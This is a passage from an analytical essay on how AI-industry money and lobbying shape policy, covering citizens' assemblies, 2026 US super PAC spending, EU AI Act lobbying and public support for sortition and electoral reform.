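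Averchenkova and colleagues also found that the government preferred incentives to regulation and was more responsive to detailed proposals. Industry wanted incentives too, so this preference is consistent with capture, but a president who disliked regulation anyway could have had the same preference. Some of the adopted ideas had not been part of the political debate before the convention. The convention seems to have put new measures on the agenda, while business and its allies in government kept much of their power to weaken them.

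The members' only way around the ministers was to recommend a referendum on their measures, but between 60% and 80% voted against this for their technical proposals. Some thought the public would be less well informed than they were or would use the vote to punish Macron. Others dreaded having to campaign. The think tank IDDRI, which Tubiana founded, defended the decision, arguing that a vote on a few controversial measures would have destroyed the coherence of the package.

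In surveys, more than 65% of the French public supported each of the measures considered for a referendum. By not requesting a referendum on them, the members may have given up their best protection against lobbying, although Macron could still have refused to hold one. The members did request referendums on changing the constitution, but those needed parliament's support, and none took place.

### What a guaranteed follow-up changes

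Governments have run nearly 200 citizens' assemblies and similar panels. Giraudet and colleagues report that most have had little effect because politicians choose the recommendations they like. A few governments have made this selection harder by committing themselves in advance.

In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia asked 160 citizens chosen by lot to review its electoral system, and promised to put any proposal for change to a referendum. They proposed replacing plurality voting with a form of proportional representation. Legislators who owed their seats to the old system could not rewrite or ignore the proposal. But politicians had set the threshold for approval at 60%, and the proposal failed in 2005 with almost 58% of the vote. In a second referendum in 2009, it won only 39%.

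Ireland must hold a referendum to change its constitution, and its assemblies have often dealt with constitutional questions. Voters legalised same-sex marriage in 2015 and abortion in 2018 after assemblies recommended both. Giraudet and colleagues count three referendums that followed Irish assemblies, two of which matched the assembly's recommendation. The government chooses which recommendations to put to voters and in what form. In 2024 it replaced an assembly's proposed wording on family care with a weaker version, which voters rejected.

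A guaranteed referendum makes lobbying that would have taken place in ministers' offices public, and Culpepper would expect business to be weaker there. French airlines would have had to persuade millions of voters as well as a few officials. But a referendum also makes campaign money useful again. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and similar companies spent about $200 million on a successful California ballot measure that let them avoid treating their drivers as employees. A referendum on AI liability would need limits on campaign spending, and it could settle a principle more easily than the details of a long technical law.

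The best-known permanent body chosen by lot is in East Belgium, Belgium's small German-speaking community. The community was the first in the country to make a citizens' assembly a permanent part of its decision-making, according to Den Dooven (2024). A council of 24 citizens chosen by lot picks the topics, and separate assemblies discuss them. The regional parliament must debate the recommendations and give reasons for any it rejects. Paris has had a permanent assembly of 100 residents since 2021. It can draft a bill for the city council, which adopted the first, on homelessness, in 2024.

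These bodies address a weakness of the French convention, where the government chose the question. A permanent council can raise AI liability even if the government would rather not discuss it. The duty to give reasons does not force politicians to adopt a proposal, but it makes quietly dropping one more embarrassing. Neither body has yet faced a rich opponent. East Belgium has about 80,000 inhabitants, so a global company has little reason to spend money influencing its parliament.

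### Belgium's panel on AI

Belgium held one of the first official citizens' panels on AI between February and April 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the EU. The foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, ran it and chose the theme, according to the ministry's website. The organisers sent 16,200 letters, and 1,170 people, or 7.2%, volunteered. The organisers selected 60 of them, who met for three weekends. The ministry asked them how they saw the development of AI in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brought, and what European governments and companies should focus on over the next five years.

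Petit and Oleart, who attended every session, argue in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026) that the panel gave democratic cover to policies that already suited large technology companies. The questions assumed that AI development would continue. The organisers gave members no initial briefing and began with demonstrations of 15 AI applications. Their list of suggested books and films included works by the president of Microsoft and the head of its AI division.

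More than 40 experts took part, mainly from universities, consultancies and business. Petit and Oleart found no critical experts from trade unions or digital rights groups. They also report that the organisers thought members had been too critical of AI in the early sessions and changed the speakers for the last weekend to "re-balance" the discussion.

The members became more positive. The official report by the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU, *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), compares their average answers before and after the panel on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree).

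| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust artificial intelligence | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI threatens employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |

The report calls this evidence that citizens' panels are transformative. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether members learned that their fears were exaggerated or mostly heard from AI enthusiasts. The fall in concern about jobs is particularly hard to explain as learning, because the members themselves warned of rising unemployment in their text and cited an estimate that 7% of jobs will disappear.

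But the panel departed from the industry's views on some points. Its final text says that AI monopolies put too much power in the hands of a few companies and could endanger democracy, and it mentions a robot tax as a way to pay for retraining. These points fit poorly with Petit and Oleart's description of the economic proposals as mainly calls for private investment and low taxes. Petit and Oleart observed only the French-speaking working groups. They present no evidence that a company tried to influence the panel, and infer a benefit to industry from the choice of speakers and the similarity between the panel's views and EU policy.

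Nobody had to act on the result. The EU had agreed on its AI Act, the main European law on the technology, two months before the panel began. Missions Publiques, a consultancy that helped run the panel, says on its page *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* that members produced a "vision" and no list of recommendations. A vision is much easier to praise and ignore than a draft law, and Democracy Technologies, which covers such projects, notes that the panel was not meant to feed directly into legislation. In a statement published by Press Club Brussels Europe, the organisers acknowledged a gap between the members' concerns and the AI Act, especially on deepfakes and the environment. The members had asked for a follow-up.

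### Other government panels on technology

The European Commission's 2023 panel on virtual worlds had similar problems. It asked 150 people from across the EU what should guide the development of "desirable and fair" virtual worlds, which left no room to ask whether the EU should support them at all. Petit and Oleart report that the organisers showed a promotional video by the car maker Renault without presenting another view. Of the panel's 23 recommendations, only one mentioned binding legislation and only one mentioned penalties for companies.

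Missions Publiques helped run this panel, the Belgian one and the French climate convention. The consultancy had lobbied the Commission for a panel on technology before the Commission chose the topic. Companies that organise assemblies depend on governments for their next contract, so they have a reason to avoid results that embarrass the client. But the French convention badly embarrassed its client, so this incentive doesn't always prevent such results.

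Taiwan offers a more encouraging example. In March 2024 its digital ministry texted randomly chosen people, inviting them to discuss online scams, many of which used AI-generated images of celebrities. About 450 people, selected to match the population, met online and supported stronger duties for platforms that carried the scam advertisements. A few months later the legislature passed a law requiring platforms to verify advertisers and allowing them to be held liable for victims' losses. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, has continued to promote the format, including in an interview with Frazier (2026), *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*.

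The law went against the interests of very rich companies, and none of the European panels on technology can be credited with a law like that. But scams were already a prominent public issue in Taiwan, and the government wanted to act. The Taiwanese case is therefore better evidence that an assembly can help a willing government resist an industry than that an assembly can persuade an unwilling government to do so.

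### Deliberation paid for by AI companies

Some large technology companies have started their own participation projects, as the Innovation in Politics Institute noted in an article on the Belgian panel. In each of the best-known examples, which date from 2023, the company paid for the project and chose its general subject.

| Company | Who took part | Question | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
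| Meta | About 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, in a forum run with Stanford University | How AI chatbots should advise and interact with people | Meta published the results and said they would inform its work |
| OpenAI | Ten outside teams, each with a $100,000 grant, and the people they recruited | How the public could help set rules for AI behaviour | OpenAI set up a team on public input, and in 2025 changed some of its rules for models after surveying about 1,000 people |
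| Anthropic | About 1,000 Americans, recruited with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project | Which principles a chatbot should follow | Anthropic trained an experimental model on the answers and later added one principle, on disability, to the rules for its own models |

None of these companies had to follow the results. OpenAI and Anthropic did make some changes, so the exercises were more than publicity. The companies asked participants how a chatbot should behave, a subject on which a company and its users often want the same thing. They did not ask whether developers should pay for the harm their models cause, or whether governments should limit the pace of development.

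These exercises offer no protection against capture, because they don't involve a public decision. They could even contribute to it if a company cited them as public consultation to persuade legislators that regulation was unnecessary. A legislature could use the same methods more safely by choosing the question itself and paying for the work from public funds, or from a levy on AI companies that gave them no say in the spending.

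### Assemblies and proposals in 2026

In autumn 2026 the Brussels regional authorities convened about 65 residents for the region's fourth climate assembly, on responsible digital technology. Hannaert (2026), in *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*, says the residents will make recommendations to the regional government. The assembly's expert advisers include two staff members of FARI, an AI institute run by the city's two main universities.

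*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a more ambitious body, a global assembly that would represent humanity's diversity, be independent of governments and AI companies, and decide how fast the most powerful AI should develop. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, seeks a formal place for local assemblies and global deliberation in international AI governance. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum.

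Independence from governments would prevent a minister from choosing the assembly's question, as happened in France and Belgium, but it would also leave no one obliged to carry out the assembly's decisions. Someone would still have to pay for interpreters, travel and staff for members from dozens of countries. AI companies and their founders could easily afford this, and a donor who received a seat on the committee that chose the speakers could influence the assembly without approaching any of its members.

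## How AI money has fared in politics so far

AI companies have little need to influence a citizens' assembly while they can spend money on ordinary politics. They spent openly in the United States during the 2026 election cycle, under majoritarian rules and with no limit on outside spending. The European Union, which elects its parliament by proportional representation, is a partial comparison.

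### Who paid

Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, wants light national rules that would override stricter state laws. According to Tech Influence Watch's *Leading the Future*, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them. Its Think Big committee supports Democrats and its American Mission committee supports Republicans, so it can have allies in whichever party governs. The network spent $37.6 million on 50 congressional races.

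Leading the Future's leaders announce much larger fundraising totals than its official filings show. NOTUS reported that they put the total for the second half of 2025 at $125 million, while the group's filing showed $50.3 million. The larger figure includes affiliated nonprofits, which do not have to name their donors, so outsiders cannot check it.

The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its central nonprofit, Public First Action, also keeps its donors private. But Anthropic has disclosed its gifts of $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026).

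Anthropic stipulated that its money could not pay for election campaigns (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). That condition may change little, because a nonprofit with $40 million for public education can spend more of its other money on elections. Public First Action gave about $24 million to three super PACs, according to filings examined in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026).

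Meta concentrated on the states, where legislators were passing AI laws while Congress was not. It put $65 million into four super PACs, then took $25 million back during the summer of 2026, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026). The Texas Tribune reported that a Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on state primaries in Texas, where the company owns data centres.

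California's contribution limits have the same gap as the federal ones. An individual can give a state legislative candidate at most $5,900 per election, but outside groups can accept any amount. In *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*, Johnson and Kimelman (2026) found that Google, Meta and other technology interests supplied at least 20% of the money donated to outside groups in the state's legislative races.

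AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats nationwide, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). About $170 million of the $250 million often cited in press reports came from the cryptocurrency industry. AI industry sources gave $207 million to federal recipients, but that figure measures donations, which committees may pass on or never spend.

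The $79 million also leaves out state races and Elon Musk's spending on the midterms, which *Elon Blew Half a Billion Dollars on Nothing* (Steinhorn, 2026) puts at $446 million. Musk's company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, but his political aims go far beyond AI policy. Rules aimed at AI companies' political committees would not cover a donor like him.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the most powerful AI models. Bores was running in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat that Democrats almost always win. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on the race, about $8 million of it against him and the rest for him. The $27 million total in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) is higher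 because it includes spending by other groups that favour regulation.

In June 2026 Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Leading the Future had kept Bores out of Congress, but the $8 million had at best replaced one supporter of regulation with another. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also supported a moratorium on new data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In his victory speech he told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from them.

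Leading the Future may not have caused Bores's defeat. Lasher was already the favourite, and the billionaire Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, gave $10 million to support him. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that favours regulation, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash nearly won him the seat. But the roughly $13 million of spending in Bores's favour could explain his rise just as well.

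The result might have been different under proportional representation. If the district had elected three members and people had voted the same way, the runner-up would have won a seat, and Leading the Future would have needed to push Bores below third place to keep him out. But the network could have spent the same money backing an ally who needed only about a quarter of the vote.

A limit on donations to outside groups would have reduced the attacks on Bores, but it would have reduced outside support for him even more. It would also have reduced Bloomberg's support for Lasher. Public funding would have given all the candidates enough money to answer attacks without relying on a rival AI company or a billionaire.

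### The November results

The AI networks spent much more cautiously in the general election. They had put $50.7 million into the primaries, and Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent, according to Stan.

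The 5% figure depends on which races count as contested and when the count ends. Stan counts the South Carolina Senate race, where Leading the Future's committees spent about $5 million on the Republican, Darline Graham, some of it in her primary. Even if they had spent all of it on the general election, the share would rise by only about 6 percentage points.

The table covers competitive races that were called by the next morning and in which AI groups spent at least $500,000. It excludes crypto money and relies mainly on *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

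| Race | AI groups' spending | Result for the Republican |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | About $5 million for Darline Graham (R), from Leading the Future | Lost |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), from Public First; $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in his primary, from another pro-regulation group | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her in the general election, from a pro-regulation group | Lost |
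| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R), from a conservative AI group | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary, from Public First | Lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R), from the same conservative AI group | Lost |

The Republican lost in every case, whether the AI money was for or against them. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least seven Senate seats from Republicans that night, and that NBC projected they would hold at least 258 of the 435 House seats. Republicans with no AI support also lost, so these defeats are weak evidence of whether the money changed votes. To find out, a researcher would need to compare each race with similar ones where AI groups spent nothing.

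The industry's own behavior is the best evidence that it misjudged voters. Meta took money back, and Greg Brockman reportedly cancelled a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future. In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Why win rates mislead

By July 2026, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). A group can achieve a high win rate by backing candidates who would win anyway, so this record doesn't by itself show that the group has power over elections.

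The cryptocurrency network Fairshake, on which Leading the Future modelled itself, shows how this works. After the November election it advertised a success rate of 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Suppose its money had no effect at all, favourites win 98% of the time and competitive races are coin tosses. Fairshake should then have won

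0.98 × 74 + 0.5 × 18 ≈ 81.5

of those 92 races. It actually won 84, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Money given to sure winners may still be well spent, because the recipients will vote on laws a few months later. A safe incumbent may remember who gave $500,000 even if the money wasn't needed to win. In the experiment by Kalla and Broockman, even describing visitors as donors, without giving details, made a meeting with senior congressional staff more likely. Giving to safe candidates is therefore a reasonable strategy for a company that mainly wants a hearing, and election results cannot show whether it worked.

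### What candidates tell voters

AI groups rarely try to persuade voters about AI. Koltai examined more than 300 online video advertising campaigns and found that the same funders used opposite messages for different audiences. Leading the Future funded an advertisement praising a Utah Democrat for standing up to Trump's movement and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also praised Republicans for supporting Trump and Democrats for opposing him. None of the advertisements Koltai cites as examples mentions AI.

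The groups probably avoid mentioning AI because it is unpopular, but this also keeps it from becoming a campaign issue. A voter who sees an advertisement about immigration from a committee called American Mission has no reason to ask where the candidate stands on AI liability, though the candidate may know who paid for the advertisement.

Disclosure rules are supposed to give voters this information, but voters would have to trace a committee with a generic name to its parent and then to its donors. It is also hard to see where the money goes. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis.

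The Campaign Legal Center, a group that supports stricter campaign finance rules, had already complained to the Federal Election Commission about the practice. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports the group's allegation that Think Big and American Mission had each sent more than 90% of their spending to two Delaware companies registered on the same day. These companies hide which firms make the advertisements and send the messages, but the super PACs' donors are on record.

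Sometimes the money itself became a campaign issue. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline", and Bores told The Intercept that the spending against him had raised the profile of AI as an issue. A group that attacks a candidate for supporting regulation risks publicising a popular position. But most races attracted much less attention than these two. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, though it had risen faster than any other.

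It is harder to tell whether candidates changed what they believed or promised. American Mission supported several Texas Republicans who promoted AI development on their websites, but they may have already held these views. The political scientist Brian Roberts told The Texas Tribune that the groups were looking for "kindred spirits" and not trying to convert opponents. If he is right, the money affects policy mainly by helping existing allies win crowded primaries for safe seats, where a few hundred thousand dollars can be a large share of all advertising spending.

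### Which bills pass

The clearest success for opponents of strict regulation came before voters cast any ballots. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Leading the Future launched in August and announced its campaign against Bores in November. In December the governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the act only after lawmakers agreed to weaken it. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Hochul also secured weaker reporting requirements.

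The public record shows the changes and their timing, and CNBC reports that Leading the Future supported the final law. But this doesn't prove that donations or threats persuaded Hochul. She also wanted the law to resemble California's, and President Trump was threatening to challenge state AI laws in court. Still, the industry got a weaker law within months, then spent about $8 million against a legislator who had pushed for the stronger one.

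In Congress, the same industry failed to get what it most wanted, a block on state AI laws, although Republican leaders tried more than once to pass one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove such a measure from a budget bill. Leading the Future did not yet exist, so that vote did not test the influence of super PAC money, but a second attempt failed later that year after the network had launched. Both failures suggest that organised opposition from state officials, child safety groups and members of both parties can defeat an industry when legislators are following the issue closely.

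Blocking a national liability law is much easier than passing a law that overrides the states, because blocking only requires Congress to do nothing. The Texas Tribune reports that the hundreds of AI bills introduced in the Congress elected in 2024 all stalled. This is weak evidence of the industry's influence, because Congress passes few bills on any subject and these might have stalled without industry opposition.

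A donor can influence sitting legislators even if its candidates lose. In launching its campaign against Bores, Leading the Future promised to "aggressively oppose" politicians in other states too, according to an article reposted by Encode AI. Suppose a legislator believes that voting for an AI liability bill raises her risk of facing an $8 million attack by 5 percentage points, and that such an attack would cut her chance of re-election by 20 points. Her expected loss is

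0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01,

or one percentage point. That is a small risk, but she may expect even less reward for supporting a bill that few of her voters know about.

The group could afford only two such attacks with the $20 million it had left, yet the threat could affect hundreds of legislators at once. If they all supported the bill, few would face an attack, but each has to decide without knowing what the others will do. Voters in Myerson's model face the same coordination problem.

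November's results should make the threat of election spending less frightening. In the most relevant case, White reports that the crypto industry spent more than $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, and he won anyway. His defeat two years earlier had been a warning to other politicians. After that earlier election, Congress passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar), which CNBC attributes to the industry's spending. But the new president also supported crypto, so the election money may have been only part of the reason.

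Companies can also reach officials without contributing to an election. The Brennan Center reports that Google, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration, while Google was asking for exemptions to let it train AI on copyrighted material. Meta later gave $5 million towards a new White House ballroom, according to reporting that Anastasakos cites. These gifts would be legal under even a very strict cap on campaign contributions. No one has shown that they bought a decision, but Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that they produced clear returns in influence over policy. That is plausible, though Trump may have favoured lighter regulation without them.

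### Direct votes on data centres

AI groups had mixed results with candidates but lost almost every direct vote on data centres. Stan reports that in November 2026, voters in ten states sided against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on restricting their construction. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained of higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

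A ballot measure removes several of the industry's usual advantages. Voters decide directly whether to allow a data centre, whereas a candidate can avoid the subject and win on other issues. Lobbyists also cannot weaken the text in committee once it is on the ballot. The Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, so many councils that welcomed one probably went against their residents' wishes.

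The near-unanimous result is weaker evidence for direct democracy than it looks. Opponents are most likely to force a vote where they expect to win, so the 41 places are not a random sample of communities with data centres. A local rejection also doesn't prove that the project was against the wider public interest, since residents bear most of the noise and pollution while people elsewhere share the benefits. Without figures for what each side spent, we can't tell whether voters resisted expensive campaigns or hardly saw any.

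The result would probably not hold in a national vote on AI liability. Because liability is a technical question, companies would have more room to frame the choice for voters, as Uber and Lyft had with employment law in California in 2020.

State governments have often been more welcoming to data centres than local voters have. Many exempt them from sales tax to attract investment, and the research group Good Jobs First found in 2025 that at least ten states were each losing more than $100 million a year as a result. Local referendums can't end this competition, because a company turned away by one town can offer the same jobs and tax revenue to another. A common rule for every state would stop companies from seeking better terms in another state, but the industry would then lobby Congress over that rule.

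### The European Union

All EU countries elect their members of the European Parliament by proportional representation, and many restrict political donations more tightly than the United States. France and Poland ban corporate donations, though Germany sets no limit on them. A 2014 EU regulation caps gifts to European-level parties at €18,000 a year per donor, so a technology company could not legally fund a campaign like the one against Bores by donating to them.

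Companies lobby instead. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, estimated from the EU's transparency register that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year to influence EU institutions, up from €113 million two years earlier. Meta alone declared €10 million. The industry employed the equivalent of about 890 full-time lobbyists, more than the 720 members of the European Parliament. In the first half of 2025, large technology companies and their associations reported 146 meetings with senior Commission officials, more than one per working day.

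These figures show that a country or union can largely keep corporate money out of elections and still have a well-funded industry supplying its officials with information. They do not measure AI lobbying precisely, because they cover everything from privacy to competition law and companies report their own spending. They also do not show that the EU's electoral rules led companies to shift money from campaigns into lobbying, since the same companies lobby heavily in Washington too.

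In 2022 OpenAI tried to shape the EU's AI Act by sending officials a paper arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3, an early language model, should not count as "high risk" in themselves. That label would have brought much stricter duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. The reporter Billy Perrigo obtained the paper for *Time* in 2023 and found that the version of the act then before the European Parliament had dropped wording that treated such systems as inherently high risk. It is only an inference that OpenAI's paper caused the change, since Google and Microsoft had made similar requests and some legislators had their own doubts about regulating a technology regardless of its use.

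A second attempt in 2023 relied on national governments. France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for the most general AI models with codes of conduct, which would have suited the French developer Mistral and its German competitor Aleph Alpha. Mistral's adviser Cédric O had been France's digital minister until 2022. The governments argued that strict rules would stop Europe from producing competitors to the American companies. This argument relied mainly on the state's need for investment, and it required no campaign donation.

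The attempt largely failed, and the final act imposed binding documentation rules on developers of general-purpose models, with additional duties for the most powerful ones. Parliament's negotiators had insisted on such rules, so a body elected by proportional representation (PR) resisted pressure from industry and three large governments. One case can't show that PR was the reason, especially since Germany and Italy also elect most or all of their legislators by PR, and their governments sided with the companies. Two months after negotiators agreed on the act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which undermined the argument that lighter rules would keep Europe independent of American firms.

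Industry did better after the act became law. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause in the main obligations. The Commission publicly refused, but in November it proposed an amendment to postpone the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

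The companies asked for a delay and the Commission proposed one four months after refusing to, but lobbying was not the only possible cause. The organisations writing the technical standards were behind schedule, and companies would have struggled to comply without them. Several governments and Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had also asked for more time, and the Trump administration was pressing Europe to loosen its rules for American companies. A delay attracts much less public attention than a repeal, so Culpepper would expect business to have strong influence over it.

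### Britain and the companies it depends on

Britain limits what parties, candidates and outside groups can spend before an election, and its majoritarian system gave Labour a very large majority in 2024. Labour had promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. It had the votes to pass them but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. In February 2025, *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the legislation partly to stay in line with the Trump administration.

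Meanwhile, the government was becoming more reliant on the companies it had promised to regulate. It signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on using their technology in public services. Its AI Security Institute, which tests new models for dangerous abilities, depends on developers to grant access voluntarily. The institute's technical staff make the government less dependent on the companies' claims, but a developer that disliked a proposed law could respond by cooperating less with the testing.

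Investment gave ministers another reason for caution. In September 2025 American technology companies announced £31 billion of spending in Britain, mostly on AI infrastructure, alongside a technology agreement between the two governments. Three months later the US government suspended the agreement, reportedly over Britain's digital services tax and food standards. This showed ministers considering an AI law that a dispute over one regulation might put cooperation on technology at risk. It does not prove that the companies stopped the bill, which a government with many other priorities might have delayed anyway. But this kind of pressure did not depend on election spending, so strict spending limits could not have prevented it.

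## Whether voters, courts and politicians would accept these designs

Politicians who won office under the existing rules would have to vote for most of these designs, voters would have to accept them, and in some countries judges could strike them down. Limits on political money are popular with American voters but often fail in court. Proportional representation (PR) faces fewer legal obstacles, but governing parties rarely want it, and voters have usually rejected alternatives to the system they know.

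### Public support for citizens' assemblies

In spring 2020, Pilet, Bol and colleagues (2023), in *Public support for deliberative citizens’ assemblies selected through sortition*, asked more than 15,000 people in 15 Western European countries to rate the idea of randomly selected citizens making decisions instead of politicians, from 0 (very bad idea) to 10 (very good idea). The average rating was 4.32, with about 18% choosing 0 and 6% choosing 10. The question described a body that decides in politicians' place, as Guerrero's legislatures would, so the results probably understate support for the advisory assemblies that governments hold.

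Other things being equal, people with the lowest opinion of political elites rated the idea about 2.7 points higher than those with the highest. One of the two questions used to measure this opinion asked whether a few big interests run the government for themselves, which is close to asking about capture. People with less education, lower incomes and less confidence in their grasp of politics also liked the idea more. Pilet and colleagues point out that people who accept invitations to assemblies tend to have the opposite profile, so an assembly's strongest supporters may find few members like themselves.

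Support would be fragile if people backed assemblies only when they expected to win. To test whether they do, the researchers told a random half of respondents how many people in their country shared their views on the EU, immigration and social benefits. A randomly selected assembly should lean the same way as the public, so people in the majority could expect it to agree with them. Among those who saw the figures, people with widely shared views were more favourable to an assembly than people with rare ones, by 0.35 points on immigration and 1.38 on social benefits. This is only limited evidence that expecting to win drives support, because the link on social benefits was even stronger among people who saw no figures, and the effect was small on the EU and immigration.

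Large majorities favour some regulation of AI, so most people might welcome an assembly on it. They might feel differently if its members heard the evidence and recommended lighter rules. A company that disliked the result would have a reason to attack how the organisers chose the members. Germann's experiment with 1,308 people, reported in *Mini publics lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs*, found that involving an assembly can make a decision seem much more legitimate, but that even minor biases in its membership matter. The French climate convention was open to this kind of attack because its volunteers worried more about the environment than the public did.

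Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger (2024), in *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal*, showed about 6,000 people in the United States, Ireland and Finland pairs of imaginary assemblies with randomly varied features and asked which they preferred. Respondents were 4.1 percentage points less likely to choose an assembly that made binding decisions than one that advised elected officials. Sending the recommendations to a referendum made no clear difference. Respondents also preferred large assemblies to small ones, and were 5.7 points more likely to choose one that included politicians and other officials alongside citizens.

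The effects are small, and a choice between two assemblies can't show whether most people would refuse a binding one. But the results suggest that voters would accept a guaranteed referendum, as in British Columbia, about as readily as an assembly that only advises. The preference for mixed membership is less helpful against capture, because it would seat people whom lobbyists already know.

Familiarity might increase support. The 264 respondents who said they had taken part in such a body rated assemblies 5.53 out of 7 as a way to involve citizens in decisions, and everyone else rated them 4.82. But people who already like assemblies are also more likely to join one.

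### What legislators would give up

*Sortition* (Jacquet, Niessen and Reuchamps, 2022) found that Belgian MPs largely opposed giving bodies chosen by lot more than a consultative role. Left-wing MPs tended to be more open to assemblies that mix elected and randomly chosen members.

Politicians may care even more about having a seat themselves. Ramis-Moyano, Lancha-Hernández and Pasadas-del-Amo (2025), in *Which mini-publics do they favour*, asked 716 elected representatives in France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Poland which of two imaginary assemblies they would adopt. Including politicians as members raised an assembly's chance of being chosen by more than 10 percentage points. Binding recommendations lowered that chance for EU-level assemblies but not for local ones.

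Only about 7% of the politicians contacted answered any of the survey, and local councillors were overrepresented among those who did. A councillor who accepts a binding assembly on a town park gives up much less than a minister who accepts one on AI liability. The experiment also measured which assembly politicians preferred, not whether they wanted one at all.

British MPs have more doubts about deliberative democracy than their counterparts in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Carnegie UK's *Parliamentarians perspectives on deliberative democracy* (2026) uses a poll of 100 MPs and 30 to 40 members of each devolved legislature. According to Newswav's *More than a third of MPs polled would not take part*, 28% of MPs thought deliberative methods could help solve entrenched problems, against 53% of Northern Ireland's legislators, though the Northern Ireland figure comes from only 33 people.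 Of the MPs, 45% feared that citizens' assemblies would duplicate parliament's work. Carnegie UK also found that many politicians doubted whether their institutions could act on an assembly's findings.

Advisory assemblies are therefore the easiest kind to adopt, but ministers and lobbyists can weaken the assemblies' recommendations, as they did in France. These surveys are a poor guide to politicians' views on oversight juries, because a legislator who welcomes citizens' advice on climate policy may not want 50 jurors to have the power to trigger a recall election.

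### Referendums on electoral reform

In most of these votes, reformers proposed a mixed-member proportional system, in which voters elect a local representative and also choose a party. Extra seats from party lists then bring each party's share of seats into line with its share of the vote. The table leaves out British Columbia's first two referendums, which both failed.

| Vote | Proposal | Support for change | Result |
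|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 1993 | Mixed-member PR | 54% | Adopted |
| Prince Edward Island, 2005 | Mixed-member PR | 36% | Rejected |
| Ontario, 2007 | Mixed-member PR | 37% | Rejected |
| United Kingdom, 2011 | Alternative vote | 32% | Rejected |
| Prince Edward Island, 2016 | Five systems, ranked by voters | 52% for mixed-member PR in the final count | Government declined to act, citing low turnout |
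| British Columbia, 2018 | PR, with a choice of three versions | 39% | Rejected |
| Prince Edward Island, 2019 | Mixed-member PR | Just under 50% | Rejected |

The British referendum was on the alternative vote, so it did not show whether voters would accept PR. Under the alternative vote, people rank the candidates, but each district still elects one member, so the result can be just as disproportionate as under the existing system. The Liberal Democrats wanted PR, but their Conservative coalition partners would agree only to a referendum on this smaller change and then campaigned against it.

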